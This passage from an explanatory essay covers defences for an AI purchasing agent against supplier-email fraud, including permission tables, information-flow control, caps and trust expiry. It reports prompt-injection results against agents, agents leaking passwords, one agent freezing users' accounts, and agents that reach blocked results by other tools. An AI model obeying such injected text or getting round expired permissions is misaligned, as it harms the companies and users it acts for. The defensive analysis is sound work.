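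The controls above carry over fairly directly to the purchasing agent. A phone call to the supplier's finance department is equally informative whether an agent or a clerk received the email, as long as somebody makes the call and the agent can't pay without it.

Agents have some advantages over people. Software can compare every sender's address with the one on file, and can hold every change of bank details without worrying, as people do, about offending an old supplier or a managing director. People also don't like to admit mistakes. After Jagatic and colleagues told the students about their experiment, its discussion page drew 440 posts, but nobody posting there admitted to having been fooled. In Abnormal's study of companies, employees reported only 1.46% of advanced text-based email attacks, according to Business Wire. An agent could log every attempt. But these advantages belong mainly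 to fixed rules in ordinary code. Varonis's agent sent out passwords even though it had been told to verify identities.

Attackers can also practise on an agent in a way they can't on a clerk. A fraudster who tries twenty versions of an email on the same clerk will probably make her suspicious. If he has a copy of the agent, or another agent built on the same model, he can test thousands of versions in private and send only the one that works. MemGhost did something close to this by training its attack on a simulated agent. A successful email may work against many companies at once, because their agents share the same weaknesses.

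Employees warn each other about suspicious emails, and attackers know this. Ho and colleagues found that attackers often hid recipients from one another with blind copies or separate emails, which makes it harder for one suspicious employee to alert the rest. Agents at different companies can't warn each other unless someone builds a way for them to do so. If they had one, they could react faster than people, since one confirmed fraud could lead thousands of agents to block the same bank account within minutes. A similar but much slower exchange of warnings let the Oregon city keep its $6 million.

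However, speed mostly helps the thief. A clerk may leave Dana's email until after lunch, enter the change the next day and include the invoice in Friday's payment run. The company didn't plan these delays as a security measure, but they give the supplier or a colleague several chances to notice something wrong. An agent can change the account and pay the invoice within seconds of receiving the email, so a company that replaces the clerk with an agent may have to deliberately add a delay.

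The clerk also knows things that nobody has written down. She may remember that Dana is on holiday this week, or that Dana always phones before anything important. She can ask a colleague whether the supplier has mentioned a new bank. The agent knows what is in its context and what its tools can find, and an attacker who has read the same threads may know nearly as much. In Miao and colleagues' simulation, the recipients had instructions to watch for phishing. They scored 0.812 when the phishing came from a hijacked account that chose its targets at random, but 0.463, slightly worse than guessing, when the hijacked account belonged to their manager's manager.

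These findings don't allow a fair comparison of failure rates between people and agents. The FBI counts losses but not failed attempts, so its figures can't show how often a clerk falls for a false change of bank details. The studies of employees and students mostly measure clicks, replies and passwords, while many of the agent experiments measure completed actions. Jagatic's 72% and the 85.7% that Xu and colleagues recorded for Codex aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from students who each received a single email and the second from a coding agent that had up to two tries at a staged business task. To find out whether agents are easier to defraud than clerks, someone would have to send both the same supplier emails, with the same records to check and the same authority to pay.

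## Limiting what a trusted correspondent can cause

The manufacturing company can let Dana's good record affect what the purchasing agent believes, and use a separate rule to determine which actions her messages can lead to. A fraudster who patiently builds a good record then becomes more credible but gains no new powers, and someone who breaks into Dana's email account gets only the few powers she had.

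### A permission table for Dana

The company might write the rule for Dana as a short table.

| What Dana's email contains | What it may cause | What a thief in her account could cause |
|---|---|---|
| A new delivery date | The agent records the date as proposed and tells the production planner | Disruption at the factory, until somebody notices that the date is false |
| An invoice | The agent checks it against the order and the record of goods received, and pays the account on file if they match | Extra checking, or at worst an early or duplicate payment to the real supplier |
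| New bank details | No change to the payment records; the agent passes the request to a clerk, who phones the supplier | A wasted phone call, unless he also deceives the clerk |

Dana's record doesn't appear in the table, but it can still save her time. The agent might pass on her delivery dates immediately, but ask a new supplier for a tracking number before passing on theirs. The agent sends any request the table doesn't list, such as one to double an order or see another supplier's prices, to a person.

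### Three tests before a sensitive action

Xu and colleagues, whose website helped coding agents five times before asking for something harmful, propose a defence called action-authorisation separation. The company lists its sensitive operations, and the agent applies three tests before carrying out any of them:

- Source: the action originated with the user or a system rule, or the user has explicitly endorsed it in the current conversation.
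- Necessity: there is no safe way to achieve the user's goal without it.
- Authorisation: the company's permission table allows whoever originated the action to perform this type of operation. The table denies everything it doesn't list.

In symbols, for an action *a* and a goal *g*:

Allow(*a*) = SrcOK(*a*) ∧ Nec(*a*) ∧ Auth(*a*)

The sign ∧ means "and", so the action goes ahead only if all three terms equal 1. With *o*(*a*) for the originator, *u* for the user and *sys* for system rules, the terms are:

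- SrcOK(*a*) = 1 if *o*(*a*) is *u* or *sys*, or if Endorse(*u*, *a*) holds
- Nec(*a*) = 1 if A_safe(*g*; *a*), the set of safe paths to *g* that avoid *a*, is empty
- Auth(*a*) = 1 if Π(*o*(*a*), op(*a*)) = 1, where op(*a*) is the type of operation and Π is the permission table

If an action fails, the agent takes a safe path where one exists and otherwise reports that it can't finish the task.

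Dana's request to change the bank details fails all three tests. It came from her, the agent can pay the invoice to the account on file, and the table gives her no right to change a payee. If the supplier had closed its old account, the change would pass the necessity test but still fail the other two, and a person would have to decide.

Under the formula, a clerk's endorsement satisfies the source test, but the authorisation test still depends on the originator, Dana. A company that used the formula would need to treat the clerk as the originator once she had checked and approved the change.

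Xu and colleagues compared their defence with four others on two coding agents, using the full attack and the same 56 business environments and scoring as before. The instruction hierarchy defence gave web content low priority and kept sensitive operations within internal workflows. Verifiable credentials required the identifiers in a request to match a trusted registry. The CaMeL defence required sensitive actions to use trusted inputs, and StruQ required a justification from the user's instructions rather than from retrieved facts alone.

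| Defence | Attack success, ZCode | Attack success, Codex | Tasks completed, ZCode | Tasks completed, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Instruction hierarchy | 17.9% | 12.5% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Verifiable credentials | 12.5% | 17.9% | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| CaMeL, as a prompt | 14.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 83.9% |
| StruQ, as a prompt | 21.4% | 8.9% | 94.6% | 80.4% |
| Action-authorisation separation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

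The credentials defence failed because an identifier can be genuine and registered even if its owner has no right to request the operation, and this matters for Dana.

The perfect scores should be read with some caution. Xu and colleagues adapted every defence as a prompt, so the CaMeL and StruQ rows show how well the agents followed written imitations of those systems. They were also testing their own proposal, and the attacker had not adapted to it. An attacker who knew the three tests could claim that the user had already endorsed the action or that no other path existed.

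The environments also suited the necessity test, because no task needed the harmful action and the correct answer to "is this needed?" was always no. The 100% completion rate therefore doesn't show how the defence would handle a task that requires a sensitive operation, such as a genuine change of bank.

The source test is also hard to apply because an agent may not know which text led it to act. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to find that text from the model's attention, the internal weights that govern how much each part of the context contributes to the output. The detector then compares the authority of the text's provider with the authority the action requires. It caught 93.4% of unauthorised tool calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. It needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet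 usually doesn't have.

### Enforcement outside the model

Varonis's tests showed that a rule in a prompt can fail because the model has to apply it. A program between the model and its tools can apply the rule to every call, even if the model has been misled.

OpenAI recommends designing agents on the assumption that some manipulation will succeed. Its 2026 account includes an email that posed as a follow-up to a meeting and claimed that the assistant had "full authorization" to retrieve employee details and submit them to an outside address. The attack worked in 50% of tests with one user request. OpenAI says filters usually miss such emails because a filter would have to recognise a lie, often without the context to do so.

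OpenAI therefore looks for dangerous combinations of a source, through which an outsider can influence the agent, and a sink, a capability that becomes harmful in the wrong context. Dana's email is a source, and the tool that edits payment records is a sink. In ChatGPT, Safe Url checks for attempts to send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. If it finds one, it either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation or blocks the transmission.

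*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) applies enforcement outside the model to an agent that forwards an invoice to an approver. A trusted program stores the invoice and gives the model a reference number and a short summary of details such as the vendor, amount and due date. The model proposes sending the invoice to an address. A policy engine checks the whole request and ties its approval to that exact invoice, recipient and session. Another program, the only one that can send email, then confirms that nothing has changed and that nobody has used the approval before. If an attacker gets the model to substitute another recipient after the approval, the program doesn't send the email.

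This is much narrower than an "always allow" entry in OpenClaw. Ma and Schmid tested their system with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted instructions. The system cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.6%, or 4 of 629 cases. The share of harmless tasks completed also fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. The policy check took about 15 milliseconds in its simpler configuration.

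All four remaining attacks used actions that the policy allowed. In three, the policy didn't tie the action closely enough to the right person or context. A rule that lets the purchasing agent "pay suppliers" would leave the same gap, so it has to specify which supplier and which account.

### Tracking where each value came from

A program that enforces limits on an agent must also check where the account number in a proposed payment came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that a web page may be safe to summarise but unsafe if its text determines who receives an email. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data with its origin and carrying the labels through each step of the agent's work.

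CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) separates planning from reading. As *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains, one model plans the task from the user's request without seeing untrusted data. The system stores untrusted text in variables, which a second model with no tools can read to extract what the plan needs. Policies determine which values may go into which fields of a tool call.

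If a clerk tells such an agent to pay the packaging invoice, the plan might be to find the invoice, extract the amount, compare it with the order and pay the account on file. Dana's sentence about a new bank can't add a step because the planning model never reads it. The policy also stops the second model from putting her account number into the payment.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives the planner more freedom. Its simplest labels are trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and anything the system derives from both is untrusted (T ⊔ U = U). The planner may open a variable and read Dana's email, but doing so makes its context untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions from then on.

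A FIDES policy can also set different rules for different parts of one action. When the agent sends a message, the policy can require the recipient to come from a trusted context while allowing the text to draw on a web search. It can also let an untrusted source influence an important action through a single yes-or-no answer, since one bit is too little to carry an account number or a new instruction. For example, the agent could extract only the answer to "does this email propose a later delivery date?"

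Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list everyone who could have written a piece of data. A note that combines text from the finance department and from Dana would carry both names:

{finance} ∪ {Dana} = {finance, Dana}

The manufacturing company could use such labels to enforce Dana's permission table. The delivery-date field would accept values labelled with her name, and the account-number field would accept only values labelled {finance}. The labels must record who wrote something, not how reliable that person has been. If the company marked Dana's emails as trusted because of her good record, a thief's email from her account would get the same mark.

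With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo. Under the same kind of enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the policy checks turned off, hiding and revealing data reduced task performance by 6.3%.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. One was a payment that the user had told the agent to make by following a document. The other may not have been a real failure, because the agent accurately quoted a hotel review and the benchmark counted the quoted words as a successful attack. In new runs of CaMeL that the paper describes, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model without policy checks. With the checks on, none did, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Costa and colleagues likewise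 found that attacks got through FIDES without its policies, so separating the models isn't enough unless someone also writes good policies.

Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in completed tasks at up to 30% across the two systems' published evaluations. CaMeL also needs a special interpreter to run its plans. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system that performed comparably without CaMeL's split between planner and executor. Token use, which largely determines what a model costs to run, can also rise steeply. On computer-use tasks in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), an agent built on CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one. An agent built on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it resent the full history to the planner at every step.

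FIDES compares better with an agent that asks a person before every important action. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, Kolluri and colleagues found that FIDES completed 50.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, compared with 24.3% for a basic agent that had to ask each time. Their own version of FIDES, which tells the planner about the policies in advance, reached 59.1%.

It also lets a person endorse a whole piece of text. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement lets the agent do all ten, where otherwise it might have to ask ten times. This would be risky with Dana's email, because a clerk who endorsed it for its nine delivery changes would also endorse the new bank account in the tenth line. Approving each payment change separately takes longer, but it makes the clerk look at the new bank account.

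Both systems depend on correct labels and on policies that cover every route by which untrusted data can influence an action. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that supply false data instead of instructions. For example, the model can mistake text inside one email for a second email from a trusted sender. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks indirect influences on the agent's choices, stopped all 108 attacks. The other defences, including CaMeL with its normal policies, each let through between 22.2% and 50.0%.

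### A false fact in a permitted field

A value from a trusted source can still be wrong for the task. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to her manager. The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is trustworthy, but the user didn't ask for that recipient.

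Checking only where values came from allowed all 50 such errors in their tests. Also checking each value against the user's request blocked all 50 errors and let all 50 harmless tasks through. A check modelled on CaMeL blocked the errors too, but rejected 16 harmless tasks because the user had referred to a person or system by an alias such as "my manager".

In a separate set of 200 attacks, 24 succeeded against the combined check, all with the attacker's text in an email subject, event description or file contents. None of the 134 attacks on fields such as the recipient or file path succeeded. Ameur and colleagues gave the program correct labels for the user's intentions and for the malicious documents. A deployed system would have to infer both, so it could do worse.

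The same gap exists in Dana's table. She may propose a delivery date, so a thief who takes over her account may propose a false one, such as saying that the boxes due on Tuesday will arrive three weeks late. The message passes every check on authority, and the agent correctly records the date and tells the planner. If the company has also told the agent to buy from another supplier whenever a delivery is more than a week late, the false date triggers a purchase. Anyone who can propose a date from Dana's account can then cause the company to spend money, although the table doesn't show it.

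The company can look for these connections when it writes the table. It could let Dana's date update the schedule but require confirmation from the carrier before the agent buys elsewhere. For invoices, the record of goods received already provides a check that Dana can't alter. These checks help much less when only the supplier knows a fact than when there is evidence of it outside Dana's mailbox.

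A company can also give away more authority than it intended by telling the agent to follow a correspondent's text. If a clerk tells the purchasing agent to "do whatever Dana's email says", the agent will treat Dana's instructions as having the clerk's authority. The document-directed payment got through CaMeL in this way, and CaMeL's designers consider the case out of scope. Similarly, in *Kairos* (2026), where a fixed policy refers doubtful actions to a reviewing model, the remaining attacks succeeded when the user had delegated authority to a document and the reviewer mistook the document's instructions for the user's own. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds similar remaining cases in four independently built systems and suggests that they mark a general limit of information-flow defences.

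### Matching the limit to the possible harm

A false delivery date and a false account number can be equally convincing, but the second can do much more damage. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, rate the risk of an action by three properties: the confidentiality of the data involved, how hard the action is to reverse, and how much else it could affect. The overall risk is the highest of the three:

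*R* = max(*r*_conf, *r*_rev, *r*_scope)

Taking the maximum prevents a low score on one property from hiding a high score on another. Changing Dana's bank details reveals nothing confidential and affects only one supplier, so an average might make the risk look moderate. But the company may never recover money it sends to a thief, and that alone makes the change high-risk. Sending Dana a competitor's prices scores high on confidentiality, and changing a payment rule for every supplier scores high on reach. Moving a delivery by a day scores low on all three properties.

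Shi and colleagues divide a trust score by this risk to decide whether the agent should act, ask or refuse. Used alone, this ratio lets a trusted sender cause riskier actions, which Dana's table avoids. The researchers' worked example includes a safeguard. If trust can't exceed 1 and the ratio must reach 1.2 for the agent to act, no amount of trust is enough for an action with a risk above 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.83. The example's scores seem to be their own estimates, so the exact cut-off means little, but a company can adopt the general rule that some actions always need a person.

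Permissions should also limit how fast an agent can act. In December 2025, an agent built into the Doubao AI phone reportedly caused WeChat, Alipay and other services to freeze many users' accounts. The users had asked it to buy tickets or sale items, and it had permission to tap the screen, with no limit on speed. In Shi and colleagues' reconstruction, the agent tapped every 50 milliseconds, which looked like an automated attack.

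### Caps on amount and rate

Caps like the one on refunds in OpenAI's customer-service example limit the damage when the agent believes a false message and the permission table allows the action. The manufacturing company could set similar caps on what happens in response to the packaging supplier's messages, with these invented figures:

- The agent pays no invoice above $5,000 without a person's approval.
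- It pays at most three of the supplier's invoices in any 24 hours.
- Its payments to the supplier total at most $12,000 in any 24 hours.
- It accepts at most two changed delivery dates from the supplier in any 24 hours, and each can move a delivery by no more than two days. The company estimates that such a change costs at most $400 in lost work.

For up to *n* payments of at most *c* each, a total payment cap *D*, and *m* date changes costing at most *k* each, the largest loss in a day is:

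*L* = min(*nc*, *D*) + *mk*
= min(3 × $5,000, $12,000) + 2 × $400
= $12,000 + $800
= $12,800

In this worst case, the company loses every dollar the agent pays. If the rule on bank details works, payments for false invoices go to the real supplier, which can return them, and the loss could be close to the $800. The caps matter most if that rule fails, for instance because the thief also deceived the clerk who made the phone call.

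The ceiling works only if the company counts carefully. If the counters reset at midnight, a thief can take $12,000 at 11:55 p.m. and another $12,000 ten minutes later, so the ceiling should apply to any 24-hour period. If the company counts by sender instead of by supplier, a thief who also takes over the mailbox of Dana's colleague can steal twice as much. A limit on single invoices does little without a ceiling on the total, because a thief can split a large invoice into small ones.

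Caps also delay legitimate payments. A genuine invoice for $8,000 has to wait for a clerk, and a supplier that regularly sends such invoices will need a higher cap. The company could base the caps on Dana's past invoices, but if they rise automatically with her invoices, a fraudster can raise them by sending a series of gradually larger invoices before a large one, so a person should approve each increase.

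Financial losses are the easiest to cap, but a payment limit would not have stopped Varonis's agent from sending out customer details. A company can cap how many records the agent sends to one recipient, but even one record may be too many if it contains a password. A list of permitted recipients protects confidential data better than a daily limit.

The daily cap also doesn't limit the total loss if a theft goes unnoticed. At $12,800 a day, a thief who controls Dana's account for ten working days could cost the company $128,000, slightly more than the average loss in the FBI's 2025 business email compromise complaints. The company could add a monthly cap, or it could have Dana's permissions expire unless somebody renews them.

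## Making trust run out after a time, a task or a number of uses

If Dana's permissions have an end date, a thief who gets into her account can take the daily maximum only until then, unless he can extend the permissions himself.

### Four ways to set an end

The simplest kind of expiry is a fixed date. Dana's permissions might end on 31 March, for example. This suits a long relationship with natural points for review, such as a yearly contract, but the date may come far too late for a permission she needed for one week in January.

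Trust can also end after a period without contact, say 60 days. This ends trust in suppliers the company has stopped using, whose permissions nobody would otherwise think to review. It doesn't help with a stolen account, because the thief's messages count as contact.

Login systems often combine a fixed time limit with a limit on inactivity. For a middle level of security, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) recommend that a session last at most 24 hours in total and at most one hour without activity. After an idle hour, the user may resume with only a password or a fingerprint, but after 24 hours he has to log in fully. The company could treat Dana the same way, with a quick check after a period of inactivity and a thorough one on a fixed date.

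A third kind of expiry comes at the end of a task. If Dana needs to comment on the design of a new box, her access to the drawings can end when the company approves the design. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* how poorly time limits fit this kind of work. An agent's access token, a digital proof of permission, may still be valid after the task is finished, or it may expire halfway through and force somebody to approve the work again without being reminded what it was for. They call the general problem authorization decay, in which authority that was right when someone granted it becomes stale or excessive as the work moves on, so a request that was valid as the first step of a task may not be valid as the fiftieth.

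Trust that expires at the end of a task needs a reliable sign that the task is over, such as a closed purchase order. The model's own judgement is a poor sign, since an attacker can keep the task open by asking one more question.

Finally, a permission can end after a set number of uses. The company might let Dana change the delivery date twice per order. A limit like this suits actions that are rare and easy to count. A thief may use up the permission before Dana does, but her next change will then fail, which gives her a reason to call the company.

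The company can combine all four limits and end trust at whichever comes first, though it would probably have to build this itself. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) found no short-lived credentials in the default settings of three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, do provide them. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells access control for agents, so they have an interest in finding such gaps. Even where short-lived credentials exist, they limit the agent's own access to tools and don't change its trust in Dana.

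### Leases

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, worked out a precise version of expiring permission for workstations that keep local copies of files from a central server. A local copy saves time but becomes outdated when somebody changes the original. A lease lasts for a limited time, during which the server must get the workstation's approval before changing the file.

In their example, a workstation takes a ten-second lease on a program. If it needs the program again after five seconds, it uses its own copy without contacting the server. After ten seconds, it has to check with the server first. When somebody installs a new version, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If one of them has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits until that lease runs out before allowing the installation.

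The server therefore needs only a clock and doesn't have to reach a machine that may never answer. Expiry helps with Dana for a similar reason, since an end date arrives even if nobody tells the company anything.

Short leases cause more checking. If a workstation reads a file *R* times a second and each lease lasts *t* seconds, each check covers the read that prompted it and about *Rt* later ones. The share of reads that need a check is therefore:

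1 / (1 + *Rt*)

In the system Gray and Cheriton measured, *R* was 0.864, so a ten-second lease cut checking to about a tenth of the amount needed when checking at every read. Longer leases gained little, because the server's total load was already within 5% of what it would be if leases never ended.

The same arithmetic applies to Dana if the company checks her at the first message after her trust expires. If she writes 104 times a year, checking every message would take 104 phone calls, a 30-day term about 11, and a 90-day term about 4. Most of the saving comes from the 30-day term, which avoids about 93 calls, while extending it to 90 days avoids only about seven more.

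The comparison doesn't cover dishonesty. Gray and Cheriton's method handles crashed machines and lost messages, but it assumes that a workstation asking for a new lease isn't pretending to be another workstation. They did notice a milder problem with renewal, which is that a workstation that renews its leases early to avoid waiting will, when idle, keep renewing leases on files that nobody is using.

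### Certificates that last for weeks instead of years

When a web browser connects to a secure site, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a certain cryptographic key belongs to a certain domain name. The statement can become false before the certificate expires, for example because the owner sells the domain or a thief copies the key. Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*, found that such changes, which allow an outsider to impersonate a site, affected more than 15,000 new domains a day on average.

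In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules, voted to shorten certificate lifetimes in stages, with no votes against. The table combines the Forum's limits with the dates in *47-Day TLS Certificates*. Its last column is the sum of the two limits.

| Date of issue | Longest lifetime | Longest reuse of a check on who controls the domain | Oldest evidence a browser might rely on |
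|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives several reasons for shortening the lifetimes of certificates. A certificate records the facts on the day of issue, and the more time passes, the more likely they are to have changed. Shorter lifetimes also limit the harm from certificates that an issuer should never have granted, and they protect people when revocation fails, as it often does.

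Some issuers are moving faster. Let's Encrypt, a free issuer, gives certificates a 90-day lifetime by default, offers six-day certificates to anyone, and will set a maximum of 45 days by February 2028, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. By then it will also reuse a check on who controls a domain for at most seven hours, according to its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*.

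The reuse limit matters because an issuer can renew a certificate without renewing the evidence for it. The company could make the same mistake with Dana. If it extends trust in her for 90 days based on an 80-day-old phone call, it will be relying on a 170-day-old call by the end.

Ma and colleagues also estimated the effect of shorter lifetimes by taking certificates that had become false and moving their end dates earlier, so that none lasted more than 90 days. The total time that outsiders held usable certificates fell by 75% to 87%, depending on the cause, although the paper's introduction gives a lower range of 29% to 67%. For stolen keys the reduction was 75%. Only 1% of those thefts happened more than 90 days after issue, so a 90-day limit would have prevented hardly any of them, but it would have shortened the misuse that followed. The estimates depend on nobody renewing the certificates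 when they ran out.

### How long a thief can use Dana's account

Suppose Dana's trust lasts *T* days, a thief is equally likely to take over her account at any moment in that period, and he can't get past the renewal. If nobody notices him, expiry ends the exposure window after *T*/2 days on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day term.

Now suppose that the company detects the theft and revokes her trust after *D* days, where *D* is no longer than *T*. With probability *D*/*T*, the theft falls in the last *D* days of the term, and expiry ends it after *D*/2 days on average. Otherwise revocation ends it after *D* days. The average window *W* is:

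*W* = (*D*/*T*)(*D*/2) + (1 − *D*/*T*)*D* = *D* − *D*²/(2*T*)

With a 30-day term and detection after 10 days, *W* = 10 − 100/60, or about 8.3 days. The table gives the average for other cases. If detection would take longer than the term, expiry always comes first and the average is *T*/2.

| Length of trust | Nobody notices | Revoked after 30 days | Revoked after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
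| 30 days | 15 days | 15 days | 8.3 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 25 days | 9.4 days |
| 365 days | 182.5 days | 28.8 days | 9.9 days |

Expiry matters most when takeovers go unnoticed. Cutting the term from 90 days to 30 shortens an unnoticed takeover by an average of 30 days, but it shortens one that the company catches within ten days by only about one day. At the earlier ceiling of $12,800 a day, an unnoticed takeover could cost up to $576,000 on average with a 90-day term and $192,000 with a 30-day term. The real supplier would probably ask about its missing payments well before then.

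Thefts may not be spread evenly over the term, though. In Ma and colleagues' data, stolen keys stayed usable for a median of 398 days because nearly all the thefts happened soon after the keys were issued. If thieves tend to break into mailboxes just after a renewal, the average window will be closer to *T* than to *T*/2.

Shortening the window also does little against a thief who needs only one payment. If he can get the bank details changed and an invoice paid on his first afternoon, he succeeds whether Dana's trust had another week or another year left. Expiry works better against someone who makes many small requests or waits for a large invoice. The company needs payment limits to guard against the faster theft.

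### Renewal decides who gets shut out

An expiry date can fail to protect an account if the renewal is weak, as it often was with passwords. Many organisations used to make people change their passwords every few months so that a thief with an old password would lose access. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested whether this worked, using the password histories of more than 7,700 defunct university accounts. People often made only a small change to the old password, such as replacing a 1 at the end with a 2. An attacker who knew the old password and could test guesses on his own computer could find the new one for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. For 17% of accounts, he could find it in fewer than five guesses at the login page.

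Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015), in *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies*, calculated that the security benefit of making passwords expire was "relatively minor at best". US federal guidelines now forbid mandatory routine password changes but still require a change when there is evidence that a password has been stolen.

The new password depended on a secret that the thief already had. Renewing the agent's trust in Dana has the same weakness if it depends on her mailbox. If each message extends that trust by 90 days, a thief who controls the mailbox can extend it indefinitely by writing before each period ends. He can also forward real invoices if the agent renews trust when her recent messages were accurate, or click the link if the company emails her one to confirm that she still handles the account.

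A thief in Dana's mailbox can't answer a call to the supplier's finance department on a number already on file. But if the caller asks only whether Dana still looks after the account, the truthful answer is yes, and the company renews its trust in both Dana and the thief. The caller should also go through the recent requests and ask whether Dana sent each one. This exposes a thief who has already written to the agent, but not one who has only read Dana's mail.

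The table applies these rules to the four versions of Dana's email. The call in the last column covers both her role and her recent requests.

| What has gone wrong | Any message renews trust | Accurate messages renew trust | A call to the supplier renews trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana was dishonest from the start | Renewed | Renewed | Renewed, unless the supplier's own records contradict her |
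| A thief is writing from her mailbox | Renewed | Renewed while his messages are accurate | Lapses, because Dana doesn't recognise his requests |
| An impostor is using her name | Renewed if trust attaches to the name alone | Renewed on the same condition | Lapses, because Dana doesn't recognise his requests |
| Dana has moved to another team | Renewed | Renewed | Lapses, because the supplier names her successor |

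No choice of *T* solves the first case, because a dishonest Dana passes the check every quarter. The company's only protection from her is the limits on what her messages can cause.

Automatic renewal can extend trust that should have expired. Ma and colleagues point out that people planning to sell a domain would not renew its certificate by hand, but software left running may renew it anyway and prolong the outsider's access. If the purchasing agent renewed its trust in the supplier by exchanging messages with the supplier's agent, a hijacked agent would vouch for itself, so the call should reach a person.

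### When people approve out of habit

An end date can interrupt legitimate work. If Dana's trust lapses on a Friday evening and a lorry is due on Monday, the agent may ignore a genuine change of plan. Let's Encrypt advises site owners to renew a certificate about two-thirds of the way through its life. For a 90-day term, that means calling the supplier around day 60, which leaves a month to reach someone. If the trust does lapse, the company can treat Dana as a new supplier, whose delivery dates need a tracking number, instead of blocking her.

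Shorter terms require more checks. With 400 suppliers, a 90-day term means about 1,600 calls a year and a 30-day term about 4,900. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who have to approve too often start to do it mechanically, and choose options like "remember my approval" that remove the end date.

Users of coding agents already do this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Hyrax describes better evidence, a test in which human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't drop during the session.

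Two smaller sources suggest why. Of the 16 people in a study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

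These studies concern programmers approving commands, and a clerk who phones a supplier has more time and a clearer question. But if shorter terms make her less careful, they can cancel out their own benefit. Suppose a thief goes unnoticed between renewals and each renewal misses him with probability *q*. He keeps the rest of the current term and then, on average, *q*/(1 − *q*) further terms:

*W* = *T*/2 + *Tq*/(1 − *q*)

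If each quarterly call has a 50% chance of missing a thief, the average window is 45 + 90 = 135 days. If the company switches to monthly calls and the tired clerk now misses 80%, the average is still 15 + 120 = 135 days, despite three times as many calls. When trust renews itself with every message, the miss rate *q* is 1 and the window never closes. These miss rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for renewals of a correspondent's trust.

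The company can save the clerk's attention by asking her less often and giving her more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code shows 84% fewer prompts when it runs commands without asking inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they can do little damage. Dana's permission table can also reduce the number of prompts, because the agent doesn't need a clerk's approval to record a proposed delivery date. People also seem to examine larger decisions more closely. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, although they may reject a plan because it is bad rather than dangerous.

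The company might let any permission Dana hasn't used in the past quarter lapse without asking anyone. For the rest, the clerk would see one page with Dana's recent requests and would have to enter the name of the person at the supplier who confirmed them. If the clerk did nothing, the trust would end. The clerk could still invent a name, but that takes more effort than clicking "renew" and leaves a record that a colleague can check.

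The company also shouldn't treat past approvals as a reason to stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The clerk might have renewed Dana's permissions ten times only because they were busy, so ten renewals aren't a good reason for a program to make those permissions permanent. The study also observes that agents denied permission look for another way to finish the job. A model that finds one of Dana's permissions expired may try to get the same result with another tool, so the software that carries out the agent's actions has to enforce the end date.

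## Trust scores that fall with time and bad conduct

Dana's permissions stay the same until their end date, whether or not her messages prove reliable. A trust score can change sooner because software updates it after each interaction. The score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that the software compares with thresholds to decide which actions to allow. For instance, the manufacturing company might let the purchasing agent record Dana's delivery dates while her score is above 0.5, and send everything she writes to a clerk once it drops below that.

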